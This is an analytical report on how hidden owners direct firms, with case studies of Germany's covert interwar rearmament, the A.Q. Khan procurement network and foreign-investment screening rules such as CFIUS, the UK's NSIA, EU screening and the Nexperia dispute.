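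Knowing the shareholders of the Dutch design office would have helped to predict which yards would build Germany's submarines. According to NavWeaps, Deschimag in Bremen and Germaniawerft in Kiel built nearly all of the country's pre-war submarines. Deschimag was formed when struggling shipyards merged in the late 1920s, and WW2DB lists AG Weser and AG Vulcan among them. The three companies that founded the small office in 1922 and their successors were therefore the main submarine builders of the late 1930s. The exceptions included the very first boats, which the navy assigned to another Kiel yard, Deutsche Werke, so an observer who watched only the three founders would have missed those.

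The scheme also had a drawback for Germany, because a front company with real customers has to give them what they pay for. The Soviet navy became interested in the E-1, and a modified version became the Soviet S class. One S-class boat, S-13, sank the German transport Wilhelm Gustloff in 1945.

### Whether the Dutch office broke the treaty

Raeder said in a 1945 interrogation that the submarines were developed "not in Germany and not in the Navy, but in Holland" (The Holocaust History Project, *International Military Tribunal "Blue Series," Vol. 2, p. 325*, 1998). He agreed that the navy had tried to keep to the letter of the treaty while avoiding its limits.

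This defence has some merit. Article 191 forbade "Germany" to build or acquire submarines, and a Dutch company that designed a boat for Turkey was not obviously Germany. Whether a drawing was lawful could depend on whose company produced it, so attribution decided the legal question as well as the military one. But much of the design work was done at the shareholders' own yards in Germany, where the treaty's ban on unapproved arms design applied. And according to the prosecution, the secrecy in the Krupp memorandum was meant to hide obvious breaches of three other articles.

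### Krupp in Sweden and German pilots in the Soviet Union

Krupp's arrangement with the Swedish arms maker Bofors relied mainly on a contract. Krupp gave Bofors its knowledge of gun steel and a licence to copy some of its guns. In return, Krupp employees could enter the Swedish works at any time and ask for any information. Bofors also took over Krupp's gun orders for the Netherlands and Denmark, which the treaty prevented Krupp from filling. Krupp passed the test results to the German defence ministry, and German officers attended firing trials in Sweden.

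Krupp did not need to direct Bofors to do any of this. Bofors could run its own business and make its own profits while Krupp kept its own designers up to date. An investigator looking only for a controller might have correctly concluded that Bofors was a Swedish company under Swedish management, and missed what Krupp gained. The agreement ended in 1935 because a new Swedish law barred foreign capital from arms firms. By then Krupp's designers could work openly in Essen, and they returned there.

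Krupp hid some work in Germany too. From July 1925 to the end of 1927, its artillery designers and an army office worked in Berlin under the name Koch and Kienzle. In Essen the firm kept its skilled workers busy making padlocks, milk cans and cash registers. Gustav Krupp, who ran the firm, boasted to a wartime German audience in 1941 that these products had fooled the Allied "snooping commissions". In 1940, when the firm asked the armed forces for higher prices, it cited the losses it had borne to stay ready for rearmament. Both accounts probably make the plan look more deliberate than it was.

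The Soviet Union could hide German rearmament better than any company could. Under secret agreements of 1922, the German army trained pilots and tested aircraft at Lipetsk, south of Moscow. Officers nominally left the army before they went. Their aircraft flew out disguised as mail planes, and the base had its own customs post so that parts could avoid ports where they might be noticed. A tank school near Kazan followed in 1929. Better company registers would not have exposed either site, because the Soviet government was helping to keep them secret.

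Within Germany, the navy used a front company called Severa. The Allies had allowed Germany some aircraft to tow targets for anti-aircraft practice, and Severa operated them, with one former naval pilot in charge and others flying. It also stored aircraft the navy had bought for later use. Future naval officers learned to fly at a civilian school for a year before they joined, so that officially the navy trained no pilots.

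### The Lohmann affair

Captain Walter Lohmann managed much of the navy's secret money in the 1920s. According to Scherff's outline, he founded many associations at home and abroad, set up "sports" clubs and got the film industry to help with naval recruitment. One of his investments, the film company Phoebus, ran into financial trouble, and in August 1927 a Berlin newspaper traced its funding to the navy.

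Lohmann's mistake was to put secret funds into Phoebus, an ordinary business that could fail. When a company is in difficulty, its creditors and unpaid staff ask where its money came from. The Dutch office was a safer investment because it had a real trade and paying customers. Germany's free press revealed the Phoebus connection, which no foreign inspector had found.

The Lohmann scandal ended some projects, and the government took charge of the rest and supervised them better. Raeder testified that the defence minister, Wilhelm Groener, ordered the army and navy to report every breach of the Versailles Treaty to him. On 18 October 1928 the two service chiefs described the breaches to the whole cabinet, which accepted responsibility. Scherff's chapter headings fit this account. They describe rearmament as hidden from both government and parliament until the Lohmann case, and as tacitly approved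 by the government afterwards. Groener dissolved Severa in the summer of 1928, but that autumn he set up another company with similar tasks and signed the agreement himself.

The army's side, however, was never quite "behind the back of the government". Joseph Wirth, chancellor in 1921 and 1922, later recalled in a letter to Gustav Krupp that he had released state money to preserve German arms technology at the firm. An outsider who traced a company to "Germany" could therefore have been dealing with a naval captain with a private fund, a ministry or the chancellor, and each would have responded quite differently to a diplomatic protest.

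### What foreign governments knew

Newspapers were reporting Germany's role in submarine building by 1926. According to a London report repeated in the New Zealand Herald's *German Submarines* (1926), the Allied disarmament commission had told five governments, including Britain, France and Japan, that Germany had arranged for submarines to be built for Holland. The report was probably wrong about the customer, since the boats under construction in Rotterdam were for Turkey, but it was right about Germany's involvement. The first new German submarine entered service almost nine years after the report.

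In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported on the German army's dealings with the Soviet Union, and Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, described them in parliament. The German government fell the day after his speech. The Allies still withdrew the military control commission on 31 January 1927. The commission stated in its final report that Germany had never intended to disarm and had done all it could to get round the treaty.

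The deception scholar Barton Whaley divides German rearmament into three phases: evading inspection until 1926, rearming in secret until 1935, and bluffing after that. In the last phase, the air force flew transport planes painted to look like new bombers. Historians disagree about how well Britain judged German air strength. On one later reading of the same evidence, British officials accepted low estimates for years and then switched to inflated ones within months. The strategist Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the estimates stayed too low throughout the 1930s, perhaps because a higher figure would have obliged the government to act.

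Purves (1967) reached a more favourable verdict in *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939*. He concluded that the government and the public were well informed about most aspects of German rearmament, and that official estimates were usually closer to the truth than those in the press. At the start of 1933, the British Air Ministry believed that Germany had at least 127 aircraft suitable for military use. By February 1934 its estimate was 338, including 62 under construction. In June 1933 a German air official told the British air attaché that trying to keep the programme secret was useless. The attaché suspected that the German government was testing how Britain would react.

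Purves worked from published documents before the archives were open, and his study starts in 1934, so it cannot establish what Britain knew about the Dutch office. But his evidence on aircraft makes it hard to argue that the British government was simply deceived. Whether the estimates were accurate or too low, officials knew that Germany had an illegal air force that was growing fast.

The main difficulty in assessing German air strength was civilian planes. Estimates of how many Germany could quickly convert for war ranged from the Air Ministry's figure of about 250 to about 2,400 in Lord Rothermere's newspapers. People disagreed mainly over which aircraft to count as military, rather than how many there were. The same problem would arise with general-purpose robots.

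### Measuring, attributing or acting

Counting submarines inside Germany gave an accurate total but too little warning. There were none until 1935, and by then a defender had only weeks or months to respond. The stockpiled parts might have given one or two years' notice, but they went uncounted because of a decision to stop inspections, and no inspector had visited the German factories that held them since 1927.

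Counting military aircraft gave good warning of German rearmament, because the Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany no air force and there was almost no innocent explanation for 127 warplanes, let alone 338. Counting submarines would have worked too, but not counting airliners or engineering offices.

The Allies knew of the German connection to submarine building much earlier, by 1926, though they may not have known that the German navy was funding it. Knowing who owned and paid for the Dutch office would have strengthened a protest to the Dutch government, but the Allies would still have had no right to inspect the office or close it, because the Netherlands had been neutral in the war and had not signed the treaty.

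The Allies' largest failure was not acting on the evidence they had. By 1927 they had an inspection report accusing Germany of systematic evasion, but they had just ended the inspections. France's occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 to enforce the reparations clauses had been very expensive and had received little support from Britain, so few people wanted to repeat it over a design office or a flying school. In 1929 the British diplomat Harold Nicolson was still dismissing French fears of Germany. On 18 June 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany have up to 45% of the British Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, and Germany's first new submarine entered service eleven days later.

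Some of this reluctance was reasonable given what anyone could know about German intentions. According to the defence affidavit, the navy in the 1920s meant to use its submarine experience only after negotiations had lifted the ban, and Raeder said that its main fear was a Polish attack on East Prussia. Both statements are self-serving but plausible for a weak navy under a republican government. After January 1933 the Dutch office had the same owners and took direction from the same navy, so even an observer who had traced the company perfectly in 1926 would have found no change of owner. But the navy now answered to Hitler, and Schuessler records that the secret budget grew greatly, helped by credits meant for creating jobs.

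## The A.Q. Khan network's front companies

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a company involved in enriching uranium. Enrichment turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, if continued, into material for a bomb. In 1976 Khan took home Dutch and German designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines used for enrichment. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Like the German navy between the wars, he worked through companies abroad. Many were trading firms and workshops with ordinary customers, and some apparently never knew they were supplying a weapons programme.

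### From buying for Pakistan to selling abroad

Foreign export controls kept Pakistan from buying an enrichment plant openly, so Khan bought one in pieces through brokers and front companies. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) describes the system in its 2007 dossier *Nuclear Black Markets*. According to its chapter *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, Pakistan's leaders wanted results and asked few questions. The security staff at Khan's laboratory reported to him, and only the president had the authority to question what Khan imported or exported.

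By the mid-1980s Khan was moving to a better centrifuge and had a surplus of the old model. He also ordered far more parts than Pakistan needed, apparently without anyone noticing. The brokers who had bought for Pakistan could now sell to others through the same companies, with the same owners. An investigator who had correctly identified them as Pakistan's buyers in 1985 would have known only part of their business by 1987.

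The network's first known foreign customer was Iran. At a meeting in Dubai in 1987, the network presented a one-page handwritten list of equipment and designs, and Iran reportedly bought about \$3 million worth. It bought more from 1994. Iran later told inspectors that it had made its centrifuges itself, but changed its story after they found particles of highly enriched uranium left on the machines from earlier use in Pakistan.

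North Korea's deal is the hardest to attribute. Pakistan bought missiles from North Korea in the 1990s, and many analysts suspect that it paid partly in centrifuge technology. Pakistan says it paid \$210 million in cash. There is little public evidence that North Korea paid Khan or his associates any money, so it is unclear whether North Korea was dealing with Khan or with the Pakistani government.

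Khan told investigators that several army chiefs had approved his sales, then said on television that the government never had. A later chapter of the IISS dossier concludes that he made most of the deals on his own initiative. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (2007), by the dossier's editor, Mark Fitzpatrick, places Khan's dealings on a spectrum from state business, such as his buying for Pakistan, to almost entirely private business, such as his sales to Libya. Khan used many of the same brokers for both.

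### A million parts for Libya

Libya had almost no nuclear industry and wanted the network to supply, assemble and install everything. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), Libya received two sample centrifuges in September 2000, ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000. Each had about 100 parts, so the network needed roughly a million, and it used suppliers and intermediaries in 13 countries to find them.

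Pakistan removed Khan from his laboratory in March 2001, and he moved his operations to Dubai. His main associate there was B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who ran the SMB Group, a family firm that traded in computers. SMB was a front company, but its real business gave Tahir an ordinary reason to import, store and re-export goods.

Tahir needed a factory in a country with weak export controls, and he chose Malaysia, where his wife came from. According to the Malaysian Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), he offered a contract in 2001 to the Scomi Group, which served the oil industry. Its subsidiary, Scomi Precision Engineering, had a factory in Shah Alam with about 30 permanent staff. Tahir's order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or \$3.4 million at the time. The staff understood that the parts were for oil and gas equipment in Dubai.

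Tahir also placed a consultant in the factory, the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner, whose father had supplied Khan since the 1980s. Tinner set up the machines and recommended the aluminium, a grade that anyone could buy without a licence. He took back each drawing once the workers had finished the part and told them he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

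Scomi owned the factory and employed its workers, much as a contract manufacturer does. For two years, Tahir and Tinner directed part of the factory without owning any of it. They decided what the order required and kept its purpose to themselves.

### A known maker and a false buyer

The factory's owners were easy to identify. The crates that investigators later opened had the company's logo, and Malaysian records listed the company as a subsidiary of the publicly traded Scomi Group. Scomi's biggest shareholder was Kamaluddin Abdullah, the prime minister's son, according to AFP's *PM vows 'no favours' probe into son's alleged Libyan nuclear link* (2004). A perfect register of Malaysian companies would have identified the factory's owners but not its customer.

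The sales paperwork traced the goods only as far as Dubai. Four shipments went to the Aryash Trading Company between December 2002 and August 2003. A delivery note from August 2002 was addressed to another Dubai firm, Gulf Technical Industries, but Tinner had the goods sent to a third, the Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. According to the IISS dossier, the contract was in the name of Gulf Technical Industries. That firm's British manager, Peter Griffin, denied any involvement and said Tahir had forged the documents. If he was right, even an honest search for the named buyer's owners would have led to the wrong person.

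The Malaysian police found no document at the factory showing a delivery to Libya. In Dubai, the network repackaged goods and sent them on. Workshops in other countries shipped parts there under false end-user certificates, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported, citing a study by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. An end-user certificate is a buyer's statement of who will use the goods and for what. An exporter can check that the certificate is complete but can do little to check what happens to the goods after they leave a Dubai warehouse.

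### What the people in each firm knew

At least 30 companies and middlemen sold nuclear-related goods through the network. Their knowledge of its purpose varied widely.

| Firm | Part in the Libyan order | What its people knew |
|---|---|---|
| SMB Group, Dubai | Tahir's base | Tahir knew the purpose |
| Scomi Precision Engineering, Malaysia | Made 14 kinds of part | Managers and staff thought the parts were for oil and gas, according to the police |
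| Gulf Technical Industries, Dubai | Buyer named in the Malaysian contract | Its manager denies any involvement |
| TradeFin, South Africa | Built a piping system that filled 11 shipping containers | Its owner apparently agreed to testify against two associates |
| Elektronik Kontrol Aletleri, Turkey | Supplied electrical equipment | Its president says he did not know it was going to Libya |
| Mitutoyo, Japan | Sold measuring machines | Its former president and four other executives admitted exporting without a licence |
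| Hanbando Balance, South Korea | Made machines that another firm bought and sent to Libya | Probably nothing |

It was awkward for the police to clear Scomi, given who its main shareholder was, and they spent much of their report arguing that Malaysia broke no rules. They also relied heavily on Tahir, who gave dates that other evidence contradicts. He said he became involved in 1994 or 1995, but according to the IISS dossier, he was at the 1987 meeting with the Iranians.

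Still, independent details support the police's account of what the workers could have known. Scomi made only 14 of about 100 kinds of part. The police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysia's own nuclear experts, who found it difficult to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge because other industries could use them too. The police concluded that one had to know about the secret network first to recognize the parts. Counting or inspecting the factory's output would therefore not have warned anyone who did not already know about the buyer.

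David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, covers the Libyan order in his book *Peddling Peril* (2010). In a review, Leonard Weiss credits him with uncovering useful facts but objects to his reliance on unnamed sources, especially in the chapter on Libya, because such sources may shape a story to suit themselves. The business papers that accompany the book are firmer evidence. The institute's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* includes an ordinary delivery note for aluminium that is addressed to Scomi's factory and names both the seller and the manufacturer.

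At the other extreme, some people apparently understood a good deal. After Libya disclosed its programme, two accused middlemen in South Africa, Gerhard Wisser and TradeFin's owner Johan Meyer, exchanged text messages. Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006) quotes one of the messages: "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all."

Courts had trouble with suppliers whose knowledge or intent was unclear. South Korean judges twice acquitted the firm that had exported Hanbando's machines, because prosecutors could not prove that it meant to break the law. A British judge gave Abu Siddiqui, who had shipped equipment to Khan's laboratory, a suspended sentence after finding that he did not know what the equipment was for. Telling suppliers little protects a network from informers and can also keep the suppliers from conviction or prison.

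### What intelligence agencies knew, and when

During the 1990s British intelligence picked up occasional clues that Khan was discussing sales. From 2000 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, put together a much clearer account. It was often ahead of the goods:

| Date | What the committee had concluded | Stage of the Libyan order |
|---|---|---|
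| April 2000 | Khan was linked to enrichment supplies for a Middle Eastern customer, thought to be Libya | Libya had 20 older machines and parts for 200 more |
| September 2000 | The network was expanding to mass-produce parts | Libya received two samples of the newer machine |
| March 2002 | Khan was running the network through associates in Dubai and had production facilities in Malaysia | Tinner became a full-time consultant the next month |
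| July 2002 | The network was central to Libya's nuclear weapons programme | Bulk deliveries were five months away |
| January 2003 | Libya's possible progress was a particular concern | Parts were arriving in large quantities |

The committee knew about production in Malaysia nine months before the first of the four shipments to Aryash. American agencies had penetrated the network, and company records contributed little to this knowledge. In *Case Study: Libya* (2005), the US commission on weapons intelligence calls the intelligence from that penetration invaluable. The source may have been inside the factory. According to the IISS dossier, at least one of Friedrich Tinner's two sons cooperated with the CIA, and *The Tinner Affair*, a collection by Albright's institute, includes a paper on the agency's recruitment of the father and both sons. It is unclear from these sources when any of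 the three men began to help.

The warning came much later if the delay is measured from the first contacts. Khan offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. Further meetings from 1989 led to a deal in which Libya received some designs and parts, while much of the equipment it had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Libya had approached Khan in 1997, but in 2007 members of the network told the IAEA about the earlier dealings, and Libya then confirmed them. Iran received its first machines in the mid-1990s, and the public learned of its enrichment site at Natanz only in August 2002, from an exiled opposition group.

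American agencies knew who was supplying Libya but greatly overestimated how soon it could use the goods to build a nuclear weapon. In 1999 they thought it could have one by 2015. Two years later, with better information about its purchases, they changed the earliest date to 2007. The US commission found this unrealistic and criticised analysts for assuming that Libya could use the parts it bought. When inspectors arrived, many of the parts were still in unopened boxes.

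### Why they waited, and the BBC China

The British and American agencies held back because they wanted to find the rest of the network and its other customers. An early raid would have stopped one shipment and warned everyone else. But the network kept delivering while the agencies watched, and about three and a half years passed between the April 2000 assessment and the first public seizure.

People disagree about whether the delay was wise. British ministers and officials had identified suppliers, banks and shipping companies by the time they acted, and the US commission counts Libya as mostly a success. *Fallout* (2011), by Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz, criticizes the delay, and its publisher, Simon & Schuster, describes a "profound failure to stop the atomic bazaar much earlier". The critics' best evidence is Iran, which skipped many steps of research with the network's help.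 The delay did less harm in Libya because the country was far from using what it had bought.

On 4 October 2003 Italian authorities searched the BBC China, a German-registered ship, in the port of Taranto. British, American, German and Italian officials had arranged to divert it there on its way to Libya. They removed five containers of parts from the Malaysian factory, which Tahir had sent on from Dubai.

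Although the agencies searching the ship had followed the network for years, they missed another container on board. According to the Arms Control Association, IAEA officials said it "escaped the attention" of the searchers. It reached Libya, and the Libyans told inspectors about it the following March. Accounts differ on what it held. The IISS dossier describes electrical components from Turkey, while Tahir told the police that a different Turkish supplier had goods on board and that he sent the electrical equipment two weeks later on another ship.

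The seizure came during secret talks that Libya had opened with Britain in March 2003, and it showed the Libyans how much the other side knew. In December they renounced their nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American officials had already confronted Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, with evidence against Khan. Musharraf placed Khan under house arrest, and pardoned him in February 2004 after Khan confessed on television. Malaysia detained Tahir in May.

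Pakistan had its own early warnings about Khan. In 1989 its intelligence service told the president that Khan was meeting "suspicious characters" in Dubai, and the president warned Khan to stay clear of the service. A secret report from around 2000 listed \$8 million in Khan's bank accounts and a \$10 million hotel in Timbuktu. Officials hesitated to prosecute a national hero who might reveal state secrets, so this evidence did not stop him.

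### Export controls after 2004

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to enact and enforce controls on exports that could help build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Before then, a country that lacked such laws could host the network's manufacturing without breaking any rule. The Malaysian police noted that their country's nuclear law did not cover the parts that Scomi had made.

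Many countries also adopted or strengthened catch-all controls, which let a government require a licence to export anything, even aluminium that is not on its list of controlled goods, if the exporter knows or the government warns it that the goods are for a weapons programme. Such a control would have given Malaysia a legal basis to stop Scomi's shipments once foreign intelligence agencies had passed on what they knew. But Scomi's managers believed they were serving the oil industry, so they would have had no reason to apply for a licence.

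The new rules took effect slowly. In his 2007 testimony to the US Congress, *Nuclear Black Markets*, Fitzpatrick described the follow-up to Resolution 1540 as "feeble, to the point of negligence". He found that too many countries exempted goods in transit or in free trade zones from their catch-all controls, leaving gaps in the kinds of places the network had used. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia followed in 2010.

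False paperwork still gets goods across borders. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman in Texas, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia's advanced AI chips. According to the US Justice Department, he and others exported or tried to export at least \$160 million worth between October 2024 and May 2025, using documents that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. A small trading company was thus able to carry on this business for months. It is not known how many similar companies have escaped detection.

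### Scarce parts as chokepoints

The Khan network had a weakness that a hidden owner of ordinary factories might not have. It needed parts that few firms could make, and a centrifuge missing even one of its 100 parts does not work. The network had trouble producing the rotating parts, and considered four countries before deciding to make them in Libya itself. It asked TradeFin to make some, but the firm gave up, either over the price or because it could not get the material. The IAEA found that Libya never received any rotating parts for the newer centrifuges it had ordered in bulk.

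Chokepoints also give investigators a short list of firms to talk to. Fitzpatrick reports that Pakistan, Iraq and Iran often sent two or three front companies to buy the same product, so that at least one would succeed. This tactic works against a seller who considers each enquiry alone, but anyone who can compare the enquiries can see a pattern. The IAEA therefore began asking manufacturers to share suspicious enquiries voluntarily.

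Suppose a buyer needs ten scarce items, and each seller has an independent 20% chance of reporting the enquiry. The chance of at least one report is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. If the ten items are common goods and each seller has only a 1% chance of reporting, it falls to about 10%. (The percentages are invented, and a careful buyer would try the least curious sellers first.)

Someone who secretly controlled whole factories could avoid much of this. A robot maker orders motors, batteries and chips every month, and its suppliers know it as a regular customer. If someone else took control of the firm, its orders could stay the same. Advanced chips might still be a chokepoint for a buildup that needed many more of them, but a firm could put the chips it already had for its ordinary work to another use without ordering more.

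## How governments define control when they screen foreign investment

Governments use export controls, like the ones the Khan network evaded, to restrict where goods may go, and investment screening to restrict who may take over the firms that make them. A government reviews a purchase, before or after it happens, and can allow it, attach conditions, block it or undo it. In November 2022, for example, the British government ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker with its head office in the Netherlands, to sell most of a Welsh chip factory it had taken over in 2021.

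The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investment in the country. Most buyers file voluntarily, partly because the committee will not normally reopen a deal it has cleared. The committee has 45 days for a review and can add 45 for an investigation. The president then has 15 days to decide on any deal the committee refers. Capacity that doubles every year would grow by about 22% in those 105 days, so a review could give useful warning if the buyer files. In 2025, however, gaps in government funding paused the committee's deadlines for more than 120 days in total.

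### Three definitions of control

The American definition sets no fixed ownership percentage. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power, "whether or not exercised", to decide important matters affecting a firm. The power can come from shares, board seats, contracts, informal arrangements to act in concert or "other means". Important matters include selling the main assets, closing or moving a plant, approving major spending, signing or ending significant contracts, and appointing or dismissing senior managers.

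In the regulation's own examples, the size of a stake is a poor guide to control:

- A fund with 7% of the votes and the right to end the firm's significant contracts controls the firm.
- An investor with 9% and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives controls it too.
- An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not.
- Nor does an investor with 20% who has irrevocably agreed to stay passive.

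Some vetoes, such as a veto on selling substantially all of the firm's assets, only protect a minority owner. These do not count as control by themselves, much as protective rights do not under the accounting standard IFRS 10.

The UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* defines control by the size of a buyer's stake and by the influence it gives them. A person gains control of a firm when their shares or votes rise above 25%, rise above 50% or reach 75%. They also gain control if a purchase of any size lets them materially influence the firm's policy. In sensitive sectors, buyers who cross a percentage threshold must notify the government first, and a deal they complete without approval is void. The government can review a deal that gives only material influence, but the buyer does not have to report it. The act also covers assets such as land and machinery. Unusually, it applies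 equally to British and foreign buyers, as Ashurst's *UK national security and investment control regime* points out.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) sets minimum rules for national screening. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 (Wolters Kluwer, *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation*) and takes full effect on 17 January 2028 (Paul Weiss, *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation*). By then every member state must have a screening system. Buyers will need prior approval to invest in certain fields, including dual-use goods, semiconductors, some AI research and critical energy or transport firms.

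The EU test is whether the investment enables "effective participation in the management or control" of the target. Under the preamble, an investor can participate effectively without decisive influence, for example through contracts or its leverage as a supplier. Member states can add their own voting thresholds. The regulation also covers investments by EU companies that foreign investors control. Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation* notes that the *Xella* court ruling had left the status of these investments uncertain.

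Several of the EU provisions address hidden owners. Reviewers must consider whether a buyer's ownership is opaque, for instance because the buyer uses nominees or many layers of companies. If they cannot identify a human beneficial owner, they treat the highest company or trust they can find as the owner, a step that anti-money-laundering law does not allow. The European Commission can also issue an opinion on several investments together, which could help if one foreign principal were buying forty small firms. If a buyer fails to make a required filing, national authorities will have at least 24 months after completion to review the deal.

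### Rules that count only shares

American sanctions use a much simpler test. If sanctioned parties together own 50% or more of a company, the company is under sanctions too, even if it isn't on any list itself. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended this approach to export controls with its Affiliates Rule. The rule covers companies that are at least half owned by parties on two of the bureau's restricted lists, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). Before the rule, a listed company could more easily buy American goods through an unlisted subsidiary.

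Kharon, a sanctions research company, shows how the rule works along a chain. If two listed companies own 35% and 15% of C, C is restricted because their stakes add up to 50%. The calculation starts again at each level, so if C owns 50% of D, D is restricted too, even though multiplying the stakes would give the listed companies only 25% of D.

An exporter can apply this rule without judging who controls a firm, as long as the ownership records are accurate. But because the rule covers only ownership, a listed company could hold 49% of a firm, appoint its whole board and stay below the threshold. The bureau would treat the stake as a red flag that calls for more checks, but would not automatically restrict the firm. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot establish how much, the exporter must get a licence.

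The Affiliates Rule does not currently apply. The United States suspended it for a year in November 2025, and in exchange China suspended export controls on rare earths, according to the National Law Review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

### One firm under different tests

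Suppose a foreign fund buys 9% of an American robot maker, along with a veto over the dismissal of its senior executives. The fund controls the firm under the American screening rule, but the 50% rule would leave the firm unrestricted even if the fund were under sanctions.

Suppose instead that an American investor owns half the firm and five unrelated foreign investors own 10% each. If the five have no arrangement to act together, they do not control the firm for screening purposes. But if all five are under sanctions, the firm is too, because their combined stake is 50%.

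| Test | Fund with 9% and a veto | Five unrelated investors with 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| US screening | Control | No control |
| UK share thresholds | Not met | Not met |
| UK material influence | Probably met | Probably not met |
| EU effective participation | Probably met | Probably not met |
| US sanctions, if all the foreign holders are under them | Firm not restricted | Firm restricted |

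The American screening test is the most useful of these for finding out who secretly directs a factory, because it covers contracts and informal arrangements. It is also the hardest to apply from outside, because an investor's 9% stake appears on a share register but its veto may appear only in a private agreement.

### The Hamburg terminal

In 2021 COSCO, a Chinese state-owned shipping group, agreed to buy 35% of Tollerort, a container terminal in the port of Hamburg. Several German ministries wanted to block the deal. In October 2022 the government allowed a stake of less than 25%, and COSCO completed the purchase at 24.99% the following year.

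Cutting COSCO's stake from 35% to 24.99% made a legal difference because changes to the founding rules of this kind of German company need three-quarters of the votes, so an owner with more than 25% can block them. The government also barred COSCO from obtaining vetoes over strategic or staffing decisions and from choosing managers. These conditions probably limited its control more than the smaller stake did. Under the American rule, COSCO could have had control with 24.99% and such vetoes, but might not have had it with 35% alone.

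Neither measure reduced COSCO's importance as a customer. COSCO runs one of the world's largest container fleets, so it could have put pressure on Tollerort by threatening to send its ships elsewhere, even if it had owned nothing there. Supporters of the sale replied that COSCO already had stakes in terminals at rival ports such as Rotterdam and Antwerp, so a complete ban might have driven business away from Hamburg without making Europe much less dependent on the company.

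### Nexperia's owner and its factories

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought all of it between 2018 and 2020, before the Netherlands had a general screening law. So when the Dutch government became worried about Nexperia's management and Europe's chip supply in September 2025, it turned to the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law that let a minister block or reverse the company's decisions.

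In October an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's controller, Zhang Xuezheng, as a director of Nexperia. It also placed almost all of Wingtech's votes under independent administration (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). Wingtech still owned the shares but could no longer use them to direct Nexperia.

Controlling the head office did not give control of the Chinese factories. China barred them from exporting, and about 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. The head office in turn stopped sending wafers, the silicon discs that the plant made into finished chips. In November 2025 the Dutch government suspended its order, but the court's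 measures remained in place.

The Chinese side then found its own wafer supply. Zhang (2026), in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, reports an executive's account that the Chinese side went from the cutoff to mass production on large wafers in under 11 months. The article appeared in the state-owned China Daily at the time of a product launch, so it may overstate the recovery. But Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, reports that the head office is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for \$2 billion over the new supply chain, which suggests that the supply chain is real.

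In October 2026, Nexperia's head office still owned Chinese subsidiaries on paper, but it said that its requests for their financial data had received no substantive response, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). A court in Dongguan had also frozen 2.1 billion yuan (about \$315 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment unit, along with their stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries.

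On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw claims it had filed in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). The court's appointees are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese operations (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

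Wingtech thus owns the shares but cannot vote them, and the Dutch head office legally owns factories it cannot direct. An analyst who relied on either form of ownership would have been wrong about who decided what the Dongguan plant made. The people who ran the plant, backed by Chinese courts and export officials, had more practical control than either owner. The Dutch state could take control from a known owner within weeks, but only where its own courts could enforce the decision. The EU regulation requires approval before sensitive purchases for a similar reason. Its preamble describes later intervention as ineffective in such cases.

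### What reviewers find

A&O Shearman counts 347 American filings in 2025, of which 207 were full notices and 140 were declarations, a shorter form with a 30-day assessment. The British figures cover April 2025 to March 2026 and come from summaries of the government's annual report by Clifford Chance (*NSIA Annual Report 2025-26*, 2026), Travers Smith (*NSI Act Annual Report 2026*, 2026) and Bristows.

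| | United States, 2025 | United Kingdom, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 347 | 1,324 |
| Closer examination | 55% of the 207 full notices | 60 deals called in |
| Conditions or other measures | 25 notices | 9 final orders, including 1 prohibition |
| Prohibitions | Presidential action on 2 notices | 1 |
| Unreported deals | 62 inquiries and 9 requests to file | 6 deals called in |

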